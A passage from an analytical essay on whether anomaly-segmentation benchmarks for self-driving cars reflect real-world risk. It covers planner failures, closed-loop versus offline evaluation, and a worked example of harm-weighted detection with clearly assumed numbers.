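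Some of these failures came from planning rather than detection. In one scene, the TransFuser++ model correctly perceived a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to drive on at full speed, and hit it. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, yet its combined driving score fell by 69.5% on roads completely blocked by trucks, vans or hay bales. The situations were solvable, since a planner that also had access to the simulator's data succeeded on 95.3% of the unfamiliar routes after the team extended its hand-written rules to cover them.

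*PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes a related fault. The model had learned a fixed reaction to roadworks, so it swerved around an obstacle even when the obstacle was in the other lane. The paper attributes this to too little variety among the training obstacles. A better anomaly map would not by itself correct either fault.

These models do not use a separate anomaly detector, so their failures do not show how a car with one would behave. *Event-Adaptive Motion Planning with Distilled Vision-Language Model in Safety-Critical Situations* (Huang, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a system closer to such a car. A small vision-language model looks for anomalies up to three times a second and prompts the planner to change its strategy, for example by yielding. But it looks mainly for unusual behaviour, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, and the team did not score it on a segmentation benchmark.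 They argue that most collisions in safety-critical situations come from the unpredictable behaviour of road users, not from unseen objects. If so, even a perfect detector of unknown objects would prevent only a minority of these collisions.

Another driving task also provides evidence that offline scores can mislead. *LaWanle* (2026) tested leading driving models that turn correctly on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short plans made from recorded images. When the models had to drive in a closed-loop simulation, they passed only 36% of the turns on average, and the best passed 68%. In NAVSIM, a small error does not put the car in a position that makes the next decision harder. The anomaly benchmarks share this limitation, since missing an obstacle in one image never changes the next.

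*DriveE2E* (2025) points out that real-road comparisons are difficult because nobody can repeat the same traffic for each system, and controlling the traffic could endanger other road users. Simulation is more practical. The tools from *Fail2Drive* are public, so a team could connect several anomaly detectors to the same rule-based planner and count collisions and needless stops. The detectors would have to work on simulated images, but the experiment would test whether a higher AP leads to fewer crashes.

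### Why a risk estimate needs frequencies and harms

Suppose a car stops safely whenever it detects an obstacle in time. The expected harm per kilometre from missed obstacles and needless stops is then

harm = Σᵢ λᵢ × (1 − dᵢ) × hᵢ + f × s

where, for each kind of object i, λᵢ is the number of times per kilometre that one lies in the car's path, dᵢ is the chance of detecting it in time, and hᵢ is the harm of hitting it. The last term is the number of needless stops per kilometre, f, times the harm of each one, s. A benchmark gives at best a rough idea of detection, averaged over its own mix of objects, and says nothing about λ, h or s.

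The following example shows how much these numbers matter. All of them are assumed, and harm is in arbitrary units.

| Object | Encounters per million km | Harm per collision | Detected by A | Detected by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 2 | 100 | 60% | 95% |
| Lost tyre | 20 | 10 | 80% | 80% |
| Cardboard box | 500 | 0.1 | 95% | 60% |

On a test set with equal numbers of deer, tyres and boxes, detectors A and B both find 78% of the objects. But over a million kilometres, A's misses cause 122.5 units of harm and B's cause 70, because B misses fewer deer.

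Making the test set more representative would not solve the problem. If it contained the three objects in the proportions in which cars encounter them, nearly all would be boxes, so A would find 94% of the objects and B 61%. A would score much higher even though its misses do more harm. ComsAmy's labelling rule partly accounts for harm by leaving out objects too light to affect the car, but a pixel of a deer still counts the same as a pixel of a tyre.

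If A causes 10 needless stops per million kilometres and B causes 100, which detector is safer depends on how much harm each stop does. At 0.2 units of harm per stop, B is still safer, with a total of 90 units compared with 124.5 for A. At 1 unit per stop, A is safer, with 132.5 compared with 170. The totals are equal at about 0.58 units per stop. The harm of a needless stop also depends on the road, so one detector may be safer on a motorway and the other on an empty side street.

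### Comparing methods and finding failures

A defender of the benchmarks can reply that they were meant to support research, not to measure risk. Chan and colleagues wanted to advance research on anomaly segmentation and speed up work on methods that automated driving needs. A benchmark with that purpose has to expose weaknesses, even if its cases don't match the frequencies on real roads. Rare or awkward cases are useful because ordinary driving contains so few of them. For example, it was worth learning that PEBAL's performance collapsed on unfamiliar asphalt, however common such roads are.

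This is a good defence of the benchmarks as research tools. It also means a bad score is stronger evidence than a good one. A detector that cannot find a crate in plain view on a quiet road is unlikely to do better in traffic, but one that finds the crate may still fail in rain or run too slowly.

The defence is weaker when a company uses the ranking to choose a detector for its cars, because the higher-ranked detector can perform worse in a new country if it isn't retrained. On the obstacle track, RbA's AP is six points higher than PixOOD's. RbA is also slightly ahead on Indian roads when both detectors are trained on Indian streets. But when both are trained only on Cityscapes, PixOOD leads on Indian roads by 16 points, with an FPR95 of 5.1% compared with 68.9% for RbA.
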